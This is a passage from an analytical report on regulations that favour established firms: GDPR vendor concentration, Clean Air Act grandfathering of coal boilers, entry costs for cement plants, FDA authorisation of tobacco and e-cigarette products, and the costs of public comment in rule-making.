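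This justifies the fall in vendor use but does not show whether concentration had to rise. If every vendor had lost 15% of its links, the total cut would have been the same and the HHI would have stayed at 146. Instead, concentration rose by 19.3% among vendors that probably used personal data and by 5.6% among the others. The data that sites continued to share went increasingly to the largest vendors. This matters for privacy because a company present on 72% of sites can follow a person across much more of the web than a small vendor can.

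Still, sites may not cut their use of large and small vendors evenly under any such rule. Sites that want fewer vendors will drop the ones they value least, and those are often small. Any rule that makes data sharing costly will therefore probably cause some shift towards large vendors. Sites' distrust of unfamiliar vendors is easier to reduce. At present, a small vendor has to persuade each site separately that it complies. A credible certificate would let it prove its compliance once. The GDPR already requires authorities to encourage certification and codes of conduct, so this remedy would not require weaker privacy duties.

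The way fines are calculated also seems to have led to some of the largest cuts being made in the wrong places. Sites with a small but positive share of European visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were nearly all European. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A site with few European visitors earns little from tracking them but risks the same percentage of its revenue. Using worldwide revenue does make fines meaningful for multinationals, but the benefit to Europeans seems to have been smallest on the sites they used most.

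The evidence shows a shift towards large vendors that recurred in 2020 and 2021. Structural bias may explain part of it, but nobody has measured how much of the shift came from distrust that certification could have reduced.

### Lighter record-keeping for smaller firms

The EU has recently moved to relax a different GDPR duty, the Article 30 requirement that organisations keep records of how they process personal data. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees already had an exemption, but only for processing that was occasional, non-sensitive and unlikely to pose a risk. The law firm Michalsons calls this exemption impractical because most small firms regularly process personal data for marketing, staff or customer service.

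In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt organisations with fewer than 750 employees from the GDPR's record-keeping duty, except for processing likely to pose a high risk (EDPB and EDPS, 2025). The EDPB and EDPS, the EU's data protection bodies, supported a limited change but asked for more justification of the higher limit, according to PPC Land's *GDPR relaxes record-keeping for companies under 750 employees*. The European Consumer Organisation objected that regulators would struggle to audit firms without good records, Mondaq reports.

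Negotiators nevertheless raised the limit to 1,000. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) contains the agreed text, which member states' representatives confirmed on 26 June 2026. Exempt organisations would still have to record any activity likely to pose a high risk, and any core activity that requires them to appoint a data protection officer, such as large-scale monitoring of people. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, expected the law to enter into force over the summer and to change "barely anything", because firms must still work out which processing is high-risk and many will keep records anyway.

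The record-keeping exemption depends on headcount alone, although the same text elsewhere defines a "small mid-cap" firm partly by its turnover or balance sheet. A company with 900 employees and €1 billion in revenue could therefore qualify.

Small advertising vendors, which lost business in 2018, will probably gain little. A vendor that tracks people across thousands of sites monitors them on a large scale as its core activity, so it must keep records of that work however small it is. Websites also remain as liable for their vendors as before. The Commission's separate Digital Omnibus proposal would affect this market more directly. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, it would alter the rules on storing and reading data on people's devices, including cookies, and would make the definition of personal data depend on which organisation holds the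 data. A small vendor that cannot identify anyone might then escape duties that still bind a platform with millions of registered users.

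## Clean Air Act rules that bind new plants harder than old ones

Many American pollution rules set stricter limits for new plants than for their older competitors, whereas the GDPR took effect on the same day for old and new websites. A much-studied example is New Source Review (NSR), a permit programme that Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977.

Under NSR, a company needed a permit before it built a large new source of pollution, such as a power plant, or substantially modified an existing one. The plant had to match the emission rate of the best available control technology. Where the local air failed national standards, the company also had to obtain offsets, cuts in pollution elsewhere that make up for the new emissions. Existing plants were exempt from these requirements until their owners modified them in a way that raised emissions.

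For coal-fired boilers, the expensive part of compliance was controlling sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and contributes to acid rain. The 1970 Clean Air Act had already limited sulphur dioxide emissions from large new boilers, but owners could comply by buying low-sulphur coal. From 1977, new power-station boilers above 73 megawatts (MW) also had to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise release. In practice they needed a scrubber, a unit that removes the gas from the exhaust.

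*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites federal estimates that a scrubber for a 100 MW boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. Installing one on a 650 MW boiler cost $65 million to $162 million. The larger boiler has 6.5 times the capacity, but its scrubber cost only 2.6 times as much to install at the low end of the estimates and about 1.1 times as much at the high end, so the rule was also harder on small new plants than on large ones.

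### The case for exempting old plants

Grandfathering exempts whatever existed before a given date from a new rule. American tobacco law, for example, uses a cut-off date in 2007. As Bialek and colleagues note, the word comes from Jim Crow-era voting laws, which set high barriers to voting but waived them for anyone whose grandparent had been eligible. The waiver could favour white voters without mentioning race, because the grandparents of Black citizens had generally been unable to vote.

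There are more respectable reasons for grandfathering a power plant. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews research on rules that set standards by date of entry, which are common in American law. Fitting control equipment during construction is often cheaper than retrofitting it, at least in the short term. It also seems fair not to change the rules for owners who have already invested. A scrubber also does less good on a plant that will close in five years, because it reduces pollution only until then.

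The last of these arguments depends on old plants closing. In 1977 legislators thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee expected most of the 200 coal-fired plants that were then over 20 years old to shut within 5 to 20 years. On that view, the exemption would expire by itself. But more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues.

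### Why the exemption delays retirement

Stavins explains the delay with a model of how firms replace machines. A machine costs M to build and earns net revenue of NR a year before maintenance. Maintenance costs C(t) a year, and this rises with the machine's age, t. In a competitive market, the owner scraps the machine at the age T when maintenance takes all the revenue:

C(T) = NR

Firms build a new machine only if its net revenue (revenue minus maintenance), added up over its life, covers the cost of building it. If a rule raises that cost for new machines, firms hold back from building until scarcity pushes net revenue up. Owners of old machines then earn the higher net revenue without paying the higher building cost, so they have reason to maintain their machines for longer.

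Suppose a plant costs $450 million to build, and its yearly maintenance starts at zero and rises by $1 million every year. (The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores interest.)

| Extra cost of building a new plant | Yearly revenue at which building pays | Age at which owners scrap an exempt plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30.0 million | 30.0 years |
| 25% | $33.5 million | 33.5 years |
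| 50% | $36.7 million | 36.7 years |
| 100% | $42.4 million | 42.4 years |

The exemption becomes more valuable each time the standard for new plants tightens, although the old plant's duties never change. If the rule raises building costs by 50%, the owner of an exempt plant earns $6.7 million a year more than before the rule. The owner gains in the same way as a firm that raises its rivals' costs, but only has to keep the plant open.

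Scrubbers also cost money to run, which affects how much utilities use each plant. A utility would normally run its newest plant the most, but Stavins describes a 1993 study by Stanton which found that utilities cut output from new plants with scrubbers and used older, exempt ones more.

If new equipment would have been cleaner than old equipment anyway, a stricter standard can increase pollution for a time. Stavins reports that Gruenspecht estimated this effect for the 1981 American car emission standards. The standards made new cars more expensive and reduced their sales by 2% to 5% over five years, so people kept older, dirtier cars. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but 4.5% lower by 1990. Cars wear out fairly quickly, but an old coal plant can keep running and delay the benefit for decades.

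### The trouble with modifications

Congress provided for the exemption to end when an owner substantially modified a plant, but this gave owners a reason to avoid improvements. Suppose an owner wants to install a turbine that produces more electricity from each ton of coal. The plant becomes cheaper to run, so the owner expects to run it more, and its projected yearly emissions rise. The upgrade could therefore trigger NSR, according to Stavins, even if it reduced pollution across the region by displacing dirtier plants. His account describes the programme before the government began changing it in 2003.

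Routine maintenance did not count as a modification, but the line between the two was unclear. In 1999 the government began enforcement actions against several electricity companies, alleging that they had passed off major life-extension projects as routine work. Bialek and colleagues cite a court case against Duke Energy. By the late 1980s, some of Duke's exempt plants had deteriorated so much that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers instead of scrapping the plants, spending several times the original cost of the generating units.

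The modification rule could discourage useful upgrades while failing to stop owners from rebuilding plants piece by piece. How often each happened depended on enforcement, which was light for much of the period.

### The effect on coal boilers

Simply comparing exempt and regulated boilers would be misleading, because the exempt ones are older and older boilers differ in many other ways. In their working paper, Bialek and colleagues addressed this partly by using differences in which boilers the rules covered. For example, the scrubber requirement applied to new boilers in factories years later than to those in power stations, so age alone did not determine whether a boiler was exempt. They also compiled a record of state sulphur rules since 1970 to separate the effect of the federal exemption from that of state limits, and adjusted for each boiler's age, size and location, growth in electricity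 demand, and other federal sulphur rules.

The published version, *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), reports that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a drop from about 4% to 1.6%. If those chances stayed constant, 72% of exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44% without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year, or about 48 days.

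For emission rates, the working paper gives an extra 2.05 pounds of sulphur dioxide per MW of capacity for every hour of operation. A 500 MW boiler would therefore emit about half a ton more per hour because of the exemption. The working paper combines the three effects in a formula:

extra emissions = (Δh × N + ΔN × h) × (e_old − e_new) + N × h × Δe

N is the number of exempt boilers, h is the hours each one runs in a year, and e is emissions per hour. Δ marks a change that the exemption causes. The first part covers the extra hours that old boilers run, both because owners use them more and because fewer of them close. The second part covers the higher emissions in every hour that the old boilers run. The formula assumes that each extra hour replaces an hour at a cleaner coal boiler, so the total hours of coal-fired generation stay constant. Without the exemption, other fuels would probably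 have replaced some coal, so the formula likely understates the extra pollution.

Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the resulting damage at up to $2.5 billion a year. The 2022 working paper put it at up to $65 billion, even though it estimated smaller effects on retirement and hours than the published version. The damage figure is evidently much more sensitive to method than the finding that exempt boilers ran more and lasted longer.

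Other evidence supports that finding. Younger boilers should be more likely to survive to a given date, and in the working paper's data they generally were. But boilers from 1983–1992, most of which NSR covered, were slightly less likely to survive until 2014 than those from the decade before. The exemption also mattered less in states with strict sulphur rules of their own, as one would expect if it worked by sparing old plants a cost.

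Earlier results are more mixed. Stavins reports that Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue linked regulation to a rise of more than 22% in the age of power plants between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Bialek and colleagues note that Levinson found no significant link between NSR's exemptions and the age of printing and paint factories. The delay therefore seems best established for power plants, which last a long time and faced very high pollution-control costs.

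Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the boiler study, and Jack Lienke had already called the exemption the Act's "tragic flaw" in The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016). Other speakers at a debate that Harvey covered for the trade press did not accept that grandfathering was a flaw. The cost of retrofitting justifies treating old and new plants somewhat differently for a while, but not an advantage that was still affecting plant retirements 30 years later.

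### A higher entry cost for cement makers

A rule that leaves everyone's running costs unchanged can also benefit existing firms if it makes entering the market more expensive. Economists call an entry cost sunk when a firm cannot recover it. Established firms have already paid their entry costs, so a later increase falls only on newcomers.

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied this mechanism in the American market for Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete. Cement is expensive to transport relative to its value, so firms compete in regional markets, and the median market has only four firms. He examined the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which came after NSR. The amendments required all cement plants with significant emissions to obtain an operating permit, which cost $5 million to $10 million by industry estimates. New plants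 also needed an environmental certification, which added another $5 million to $10 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took 12 years to issue final limits for the newly regulated pollutants, so during that time the amendments did not directly change the cost of producing cement.

Ryan could not observe entry costs, so he inferred them from what firms did. He first estimated how often firms entered, left or expanded, given their own and their competitors' capacity. He then calculated the costs that would make those choices the most profitable. In his data, fifteen plants entered before 1990 and four afterwards. From this drop he inferred that the average entry cost rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. His estimates of the costs of investing and of leaving the market did not change significantly.

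The increase of about $40 million is at least four times the industry's estimate of the cost of certification. Certification may have caused delays and risks that the industry's figure omits. But the method compares only the years before and after 1990, so its estimate of entry costs would also include the effect of anything else that discouraged new plants and was left out of the model.

### Two simulated markets

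To find out who gained, Ryan simulated a regional market with room for four firms and with demand like Alabama's. He ran it for 200 periods with the lower entry cost from before 1990, and again with the higher one. He did both runs first for an empty market with four firms considering entry, and then for a market with two established firms, one with twice the capacity of the other, and two more considering entry.

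| Result (lower entry cost → higher) | Starting from an empty market | Starting from two established firms |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of profit per firm | $43.9 million → $33.4 million | $223.3 million → $231.6 million |
| Periods with four active firms | 136 → 84 | 132 → 78 |
| Periods with two active firms | 8 → 21 | 9 → 23 |
| Average price per ton | $66.66 → $68.12 | $66.82 → $68.36 |

(Ryan labels the profits as totals, but they appear to be averages per firm, since the larger established firm alone earns $549 million.)

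Competition falls by about the same amount in both markets, and customers pay about 2% more. Profits move in opposite directions because of who pays to enter. In the empty market, every firm pays the higher entry cost. Because firms expect fewer competitors, some are willing to pay even more to enter, and together they spend the extra profit that weaker competition would have brought. In the second market, the established firms have no further entry costs, so they keep the gain from facing fewer rivals.

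The larger of the two established firms gains about $33 million. It also has to obtain an operating permit, which costs $5 million to $10 million, but it still ends up more than $20 million better off. An estimate based only on compliance costs would have shown a loss for the firm.

In the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021), the share of time with only two active firms in the established market rises from 4% to 11%. In Ryan's original article, the increase is about 14 periods out of 200, with a standard error of 10, so the true change could be zero. The fall in the time with four active firms is somewhat better established, at 50 periods with a standard error of 27.

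Ryan estimates that higher entry costs reduced the combined gains of cement buyers and producers by at least $810 million nationwide, but his figures also leave out the benefits of the cleaner air that comes with lower cement output. The simulations also don't show whether the rule was structurally biased. The certification it requires has the sensible purpose of assessing a new plant's effect on local air and water before it is built. The cost to newcomers would count as structural bias only to the extent that a cheaper assessment could do the same job.

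### A phase-out date

Congress expected power plants to last 30 years and could have written that into the law. Every plant would then have had to close at 30 or meet the standard for new plants. In the example with a 50% increase in building costs, the owner would have lost the extra 6.7 years but kept the full life he had planned for when he invested. He would have paid for a retrofit only if the plant was worth keeping open afterwards.

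An end date for the exemption would have been harder to avoid than the modification rule, because owners can postpone or disguise an upgrade but cannot stop a plant from ageing. It would have been politically vulnerable, though, since owners who benefit from an exemption have every reason to ask for an extension as the date approaches. A single national date could also have forced many plants to close at once, so tying the deadline to each plant's age would have been safer.

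Stavins favours a selective and gradual phase-out of rules that differ by date of entry. He suggests that such rules do most harm where equipment lasts a long time, where new equipment is much cleaner, and where old equipment pollutes more as it ages. Coal plants clearly last a long time, and the scrubber requirement made new ones much cleaner than old ones. But his case against these rules is based more on theory than on tests of the alternatives, and he calls for more research before deciding which exemptions to end first.

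### Tradable permits

Stavins's main alternative is a limit on total emissions, with permits that companies can trade. Congress created such a system for sulphur dioxide, the Acid Rain Program, in 1990. It covered the largest boilers first and later all those above 25 MW. If a permit for one ton costs $200, a plant that emits 10,000 tons a year uses permits worth $2 million, regardless of its age. An owner who received the permits free still bears this cost, because he could have sold them instead.

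Trading also moves the cuts to where they are cheapest. Stavins cites Swift's estimate that the controls NSR required on efficient new gas turbines, which were already clean, cost more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed. That was 25 to 75 times the cost of cuts available at existing plants.

Congress gave some of the sulphur permits free to plants that had operated between 1985 and 1987, a form of grandfathering, while newcomers had to buy theirs. But as Bialek and colleagues point out, owners kept receiving the free permits even after they closed a plant, so the permits gave them no reason to keep it open. The free permits therefore gave existing owners a financial advantage without affecting which plants ran, and an auction would have removed even that advantage.

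Congress added the permit system without ending NSR's exemption, and Bialek-Gregory and colleagues found that the exemption still had strong effects despite this and other later policies. Permit prices ranged from one cent to $860 a ton, and at the low end they gave old plants almost no reason to cut emissions. Permits could have protected the air as well as NSR did, with less bias against new plants, only if they had replaced the separate standards for old and new plants and the limit on total emissions had been tight enough to keep the price up. Because sulphur dioxide does more harm in some places than in others, Stavins would keep local air-quality standards to prevent trading from concentrating it.

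Federal rules for existing plants eventually covered the old coal plants too. Writing about their book in Power Magazine, Revesz and Lienke mention the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards and say that most coal plants from before 1970 were expected to retire within several years. Cheap natural gas was also pushing coal out at the time, so the retirements do not measure the effect of the newer rules.

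Tradable permits would do less for cement, because they would not lower the cost of certifying a new plant and, Ryan warns, could worsen market power in an industry with few firms. In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012) therefore examined carbon rules for cement that return part of the compliance cost to firms as a production subsidy, which would discourage them from cutting output to raise prices. A newcomer would still pay the sunk cost of entry, so a government that wanted more competition would need to make certification cheaper or pay for part of it.

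## Premarket authorisation of tobacco products and e-cigarettes

American tobacco law separates old products from new ones even more sharply than the Clean Air Act separates old and new power plants. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a cigarette that was on sale on 15 February 2007 may stay on sale without approval. A newer product generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can be sold. This is a form of licensing, but it applies to products rather than companies, so an established firm also has to apply for each new product it launches.

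### Old products, equivalent products and new ones

The U.S. Code's *Application for review of certain tobacco products* sets out the licensing rules. A product counts as new if it was not on the American market on the cut-off date in February 2007, or if its maker has since changed its design, ingredients or nicotine content. The easier way to sell such a product is to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one that was on the market on that date. It must either have the same characteristics as the older product or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of public health.

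A product with no such predecessor needs a full application. The maker submits the known research on the product's health risks, along with its ingredients, manufacturing methods, samples and labels. The FDA has 180 days to decide, and it must refuse unless the evidence shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency applies this test to the whole population, so it considers whether the product will help existing users to quit and whether it will lead other people to start.

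The cut-off date was the day Senator Edward Kennedy introduced an earlier version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 625* (2007). This meant companies could not gain by rushing products out during the 28 months Congress then spent debating. The Act was fairly lenient towards products that companies launched in the meantime. A product that went on sale before 22 March 2011 could stay on the market if the company had filed an equivalence report by then, unless the FDA ruled against it.

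### Why Philip Morris supported the law

Philip Morris lobbied for the law. It had 50.4% of the American cigarette market in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. The company told legislators in a letter that it supported the law because it would make tobacco policy more stable and predictable. Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures* adds that the company wanted national manufacturing standards and action against counterfeit and contraband cigarettes. A lawyer for its parent company, Altria, also expected the law to improve the company's reputation, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

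Philip Morris's competitors expected the law to preserve its lead. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, told the same magazine that the bill was the most anti-competitive in decades. By 2007 some critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to Oneindia (2007). Reynolds, Lorillard and four other companies sued the government over the Act in 2009. Philip Morris was not among the plaintiffs named in the U.S. government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009).

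The rivals objected to the Act's limits on marketing as well as on new products. In CSP Daily News' *Obama Bound*, a competitor's spokeswoman said that marketing limits make it harder to persuade smokers to switch brands, and that in a shrinking market one company can grow only by taking sales from another.

Less switching between brands would help the market leader, as a simple calculation shows. Investor's Business Daily put Philip Morris's share at about 51% and Reynolds's at about 28%. Suppose that 10% of smokers (an invented figure) leave their brand each year, and that a third of them go to Philip Morris, a third to Reynolds and a third to all the other companies combined. Philip Morris loses 5.1 percentage points and gains 3.3, so its share falls by 1.8 points. Reynolds loses 2.8 and gains 3.3, so its share rises by 0.5. If the law halves switching, Philip Morris's yearly loss shrinks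 by 0.9 points and Reynolds's yearly gain shrinks by about a quarter of a point.

Company statements are weak evidence of motive, because every company had reason to present its position as a matter of principle. The split within the industry is better evidence that companies expected the rules to favour some of them over others, since the same duties would apply to all. But market share may not have been Philip Morris's only motive. Analysts cited by Oneindia also mentioned lower legal risks and a possible route to less harmful products. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), a law review article, reports that the American Lung Association's chief lobbyist was cynical at first but came to believe that the company had really changed its aims.

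### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists objected to drinking, so they supported laws that closed bars on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because closing the bars removed their legal competition for a day. The two groups could want the same rule without sharing a goal or cooperating.

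Yandle joined a government council in 1976 to review costly proposed regulations. He expected the affected industries to welcome his help, but some of their representatives feared that he would succeed in removing the rules. He concluded that firms often want protection from competition and new technology. He thought they were most likely to get it when the rule also addressed a widely shared public concern.

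In the tobacco case, most health organisations were the Baptists and Philip Morris was the bootlegger, but some public-health doctors opposed the bill. Landman reports that Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians called it "a big gift to Philip Morris". He objected that the bill protected existing products and made it harder to introduce newer, potentially less harmful ones.

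Yandle's theory helps explain why such rules pass and are hard to repeal. It does not show that the rules are bad, or that the tobacco law would have failed without Philip Morris.

Yandle also noted that technological change can leave firms hampered by the rules that once protected them. Altria later faced a similar problem with e-cigarettes, which it needed licences to sell.

### E-cigarettes and the 2007 cut-off

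E-cigarettes heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, so the user inhales an aerosol instead of smoke. They reached the American market in the mid-2000s, and sales grew rapidly in the 2010s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025). In 2016 the FDA used its power under the Act to extend the licensing rules to e-cigarettes.

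Almost no e-cigarette then on sale had been on the market in February 2007, so nearly every one needed a full application, and almost the whole e-cigarette market was at risk. The same date had protected most of the cigarette market, and a cigarette maker could still compare a new cigarette with an old one instead of filing a full application.

The FDA postponed enforcement to give companies time to apply. By the deadline of 9 September 2020, it had received applications for more than 6 million products. The number was so high partly because each variation counts separately, so a firm that sells 30 flavours in four nicotine strengths has 120 products.

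Much of the compliance cost is fixed for each product rather than for each firm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence for one product costs $1 million. That is 0.5% of annual sales for a pod that sells $200 million a year. A shop that mixes 100 liquids and sells $20,000 of each a year would have to spend $100 million to get them all authorised, against annual sales of $2 million. One study can cover several products, which narrows the gap, but a firm with a few best-sellers still has a large advantage over one with many minor flavours.

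Courthouse News reports that some small firms pooled their money to collect data. At the other end of the market, Vaping360's *FDA Authorizes First Menthol Vapes* reports that Altria bought the e-cigarette maker NJOY in March 2023 for $2.75 billion and agreed to pay another $250 million if the FDA authorised one particular menthol pod. The FDA did so in 2024. The additional payment suggests how much a single authorisation can be worth, though it does not measure the cost of applying.

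### A million refusals and the Supreme Court

Before the 2020 deadline, the FDA told applicants that it did not expect long-term studies but would require valid scientific evidence. In July 2021 the agency stated in an internal memo that it would probably refuse applications without a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time. A replacement memo in August, almost a year after the deadline, allowed other types of study if they reliably compared how well flavoured and tobacco-flavoured products helped smokers to switch or cut down.

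The FDA refused 55,000 flavoured products that August, according to Courthouse News. Its refusals for the year exceeded one million, according to the Supreme Court opinion excerpted in Tobacco Control Laws' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC, d/b/a Triton Distribution* (2025). Two of the refused companies, Triton and Vapetasia, sold bottled liquids in flavours such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". They had submitted existing studies and plans for keeping their products away from minors. A federal appeals court agreed that the FDA had changed its requirements without fair notice.

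On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court reasoned that the FDA's guidance had consistently asked for rigorous evidence without specifying which studies to run, and that the Act allowed the agency to develop its standard case by case. The FDA had also declined to read the companies' marketing plans, and it did not contest the finding that this was an error. The Court returned the case to the appeals court to decide whether the error had made any difference. The Supreme Court left open whether the FDA should have set its requirements through formal rule-making.

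The ruling settled whether the FDA had acted lawfully on most of the disputed points, but not whether its standard favoured anyone. An unclear standard probably favours rich applicants, because a large company that is unsure what evidence will suffice can pay for a full trial, while a small one has to guess. Large companies did not always succeed, however. The FDA also refused berry- and menthol-flavoured e-cigarettes from R.J. Reynolds.

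### Who holds the authorisations

By 28 August 2026 the FDA had authorised 48 e-cigarette products, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026). That is at most one in 125,000 of the original 6 million, since some of the 48 may come from later applications. The total counts devices and refill pods separately. When it stood at 45 in May, Vaping360's *Updated List of FDA-Authorized Vapes* counted only six vapes that people could buy.

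| Company | Authorised products |
|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds Vapor (Vuse) | 16 |
| NJOY (owned by Altria) | 10 |
| Juul Labs | 8 |
| Logic | 8 |
| Glas | 6 |

Companies in the Reynolds and Altria groups hold 26 of the 48 authorisations, or 54%. Reynolds, which fought the law in 2009, now holds more e-cigarette authorisations than any other company. The figure for Reynolds comes from the FDA's May list (FDA, 2026), and the one for NJOY from its June 2024 list (FDA, 2024). The figures for Juul and Glas combine Vaping360's list with the August announcement, and Logic's figure is the remainder.

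Companies outside the big cigarette groups can win authorisation. Glas, a Los Angeles firm according to ConsumerAffairs' *FDA approves new flavored e-cigarette products*, received the first authorisations for fruit flavours in May 2026. Users must verify their age with a government-issued ID and pair the device with a smartphone, and the device stops working if they separate it from the phone. The FDA (2026) concluded that this technology, together with limits on marketing, should reduce use by young people.

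Glas also supplied a three-month randomised trial of 400 smokers (National Law Review, *FDA Authorizes Glas Flavored ENDS Products, Opening an Age-Gating Pathway for Flavors*, 2026). Of those who received fruit-flavoured pods, 13% stopped smoking completely, compared with 21% of those who received Glas's tobacco or menthol pods. The trial therefore showed no added benefit from fruit flavours, and the FDA had refused Triton in 2021 for lacking evidence of such a benefit. The FDA accepted Glas's age lock as another way to meet the public-health test. Any company may use this route, but it mainly helps firms that make their own devices, because a seller of bottled liquid cannot put an electronic lock on a bottle.

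### The public-health reply

Defenders of strict review reply that keeping products off the market is part of its purpose, so the million refusals show that it is working as intended. In the Act's findings, printed in the U.S. Code's *Tobacco Products*, Congress called children's tobacco use "a pediatric disease of considerable proportions". By 2015 e-cigarettes had overtaken cigarettes among American high-school students, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American Bazaar reports that people credit the crackdown on sweet flavours with helping to reduce teenage vaping.

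How strict the review should be depends on how many people a product helps and harms. Let S be the number of smokers who switch to it completely, N the number of people who start using it and would otherwise have used nothing, and r its harm as a share of a cigarette's. A rough measure of its benefit is

S(1 − r) − Nr

This formula shows what the two sides disagree about, although the FDA does not use it. If an e-cigarette is a fifth as harmful as a cigarette (r = 0.2), it does more good than harm as long as it attracts fewer than four new users for each smoker who switches. If it is half as harmful, the limit is one new user. The limit is lower for anyone who gives more weight to harm to a child than to harm to an adult smoker, and lower still if some new users go on to smoke cigarettes.

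For an ordinary cigarette r is 1, so the result is −N, and a new brand would fail if it attracted even one new user. The public-health test therefore cannot justify the exemption for cigarettes that were on sale in 2007. The best defence of the exemption is practical. Applying the test to every cigarette would in effect have banned a product that more than 25 million Americans still smoke, by the FDA's figure, and to which many of them are addicted. That is a reason to leave cigarettes on sale, but it does not explain why a product with fewer toxins should face a test from which those cigarettes are exempt, unless its appeal to young people outweighs the benefit to smokers.

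Concern for young people can justify refusing a sweet flavour from any company, but it does not require the FDA to leave applicants guessing which studies to run, or each small firm to pay for similar research. The agency could publish an accepted study design in advance, and the government could fund shared trials for similar liquids. To the extent that these changes would protect the public equally well, the present burden on small firms is a structural bias. The FDA may be moving in this direction. 2Firsts' *Cliff Douglas* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Douglas, a tobacco-policy specialist, said possible reforms to the agency's reviews could be a "welcome correction" if they made the route to authorisation more efficient and predictable for lower-risk products with good evidence.

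### What a licence is worth without enforcement

Most e-cigarettes on the American market have no authorisation. Gromov (2026) writes in *The Majority of E-cigarettes on the Market are Illegal* that many of these are disposable devices that cost less, hold more liquid and contain stronger nicotine than the authorised products. Sellers of unauthorised products avoid the cost of an application and can offer flavours that the FDA has refused to others.

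Let G be the extra profit that a licensed company would earn if every unlicensed competitor disappeared, e the share of that competition that enforcement actually removes, and C the cost of getting and keeping the licence. Compared with having no licensing rule at all, the company gains

eG − C

With G at $100 million and C at $30 million (both invented), a licensed firm gains only if enforcement removes more than 30% of the unlicensed competition. Below that level, the licence is a burden even for the firms that hold one. Gromov's account covers the number of illegal products but not their sales, so we cannot tell from it whether real licence holders are above that level. Altria promised $250 million for one menthol pod, which suggests that it expected to be well above 30%. Young users had already begun moving to disposables by then, so Altria either thought a licence was valuable despite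 them or expected stricter enforcement.

Weak enforcement hurts a law-abiding small firm most. If it obeys a refusal, it loses its whole business to sellers who ignore the law, much as honest French employers lost out to those who under-reported their staff. Congress made this problem worse in March 2022, when it also imposed deadlines on products with nicotine from sources other than tobacco. Their makers had 30 days from the law's effective date to apply and 90 days to get an authorisation or stop selling, even if the FDA was still reviewing their application. Because the FDA has 180 days to decide, a firm could apply on time and still have to stop selling while it waited. Cigarette makers that filed equivalence reports under the 2009 Act had been able to keep selling during the FDA's review.

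Sellers of unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes now resemble Yandle's original bootleggers more closely than Philip Morris did, because they can take over the customers of any competitor that withdraws a product after being refused authorisation.

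## Public comment and the drafting of AI rules

The FDA worked out what evidence it wanted for flavoured e-cigarettes partly in internal memos that applicants could not comment on. American agencies usually make general rules more openly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final version.

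This procedure, known as notice and comment, is itself formally neutral. A retired teacher may comment on the same terms as an oil company, but the company can pay engineers and lawyers to read the proposal, while she has to read it herself.

### What it costs to take part

Suppose a party would gain S if an agency changed a proposal in its favour, and a good comment raises the chance of that change by p. The comment costs c to write. The party also has to spend K on learning the subject and the procedure, but it can spread this over the n proceedings it expects to join. Commenting pays if

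pS > c + K/n

In this invented example, a comment has a 2% chance of securing the outcome the commenter wants (p), each comment costs $10,000 (c), and each commenter has a one-time cost of $100,000 (K). A trade association that joins 20 proceedings spends an average of $15,000 on each, so it should comment whenever it has more than $750,000 at stake. A group that comments only once needs a stake of $5.5 million. If a rule would cost 100,000 households $100 each, they have $10 million at stake between them, but each household's expected gain from commenting is $2.

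Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) describes the advantage that experience gives in lawsuits. It contrasts "repeat players", such as an insurance company, with "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car accident. The insurer knows the procedure, has specialists on hand and gets to know the court's staff. It can also plan for future cases, settling a claim that might set a bad precedent and fighting one that might set a good one, whereas the injured person just wants as much money as possible. Over the years the precedents come to favour the insurer, even if every judge is impartial.

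In a footnote, Galanter suggests that the same holds for rule-making. His example is parking rules near a pier, which came to favour the shipping companies and dockworkers who were always there over the visitors. Repeat players need not be businesses. He quotes a lobbyist for the women's movement who said that the most threatening thing she could tell legislators was "that we'll be back". One-shotters have an advantage too, since they can fight without fear of reprisal next time.

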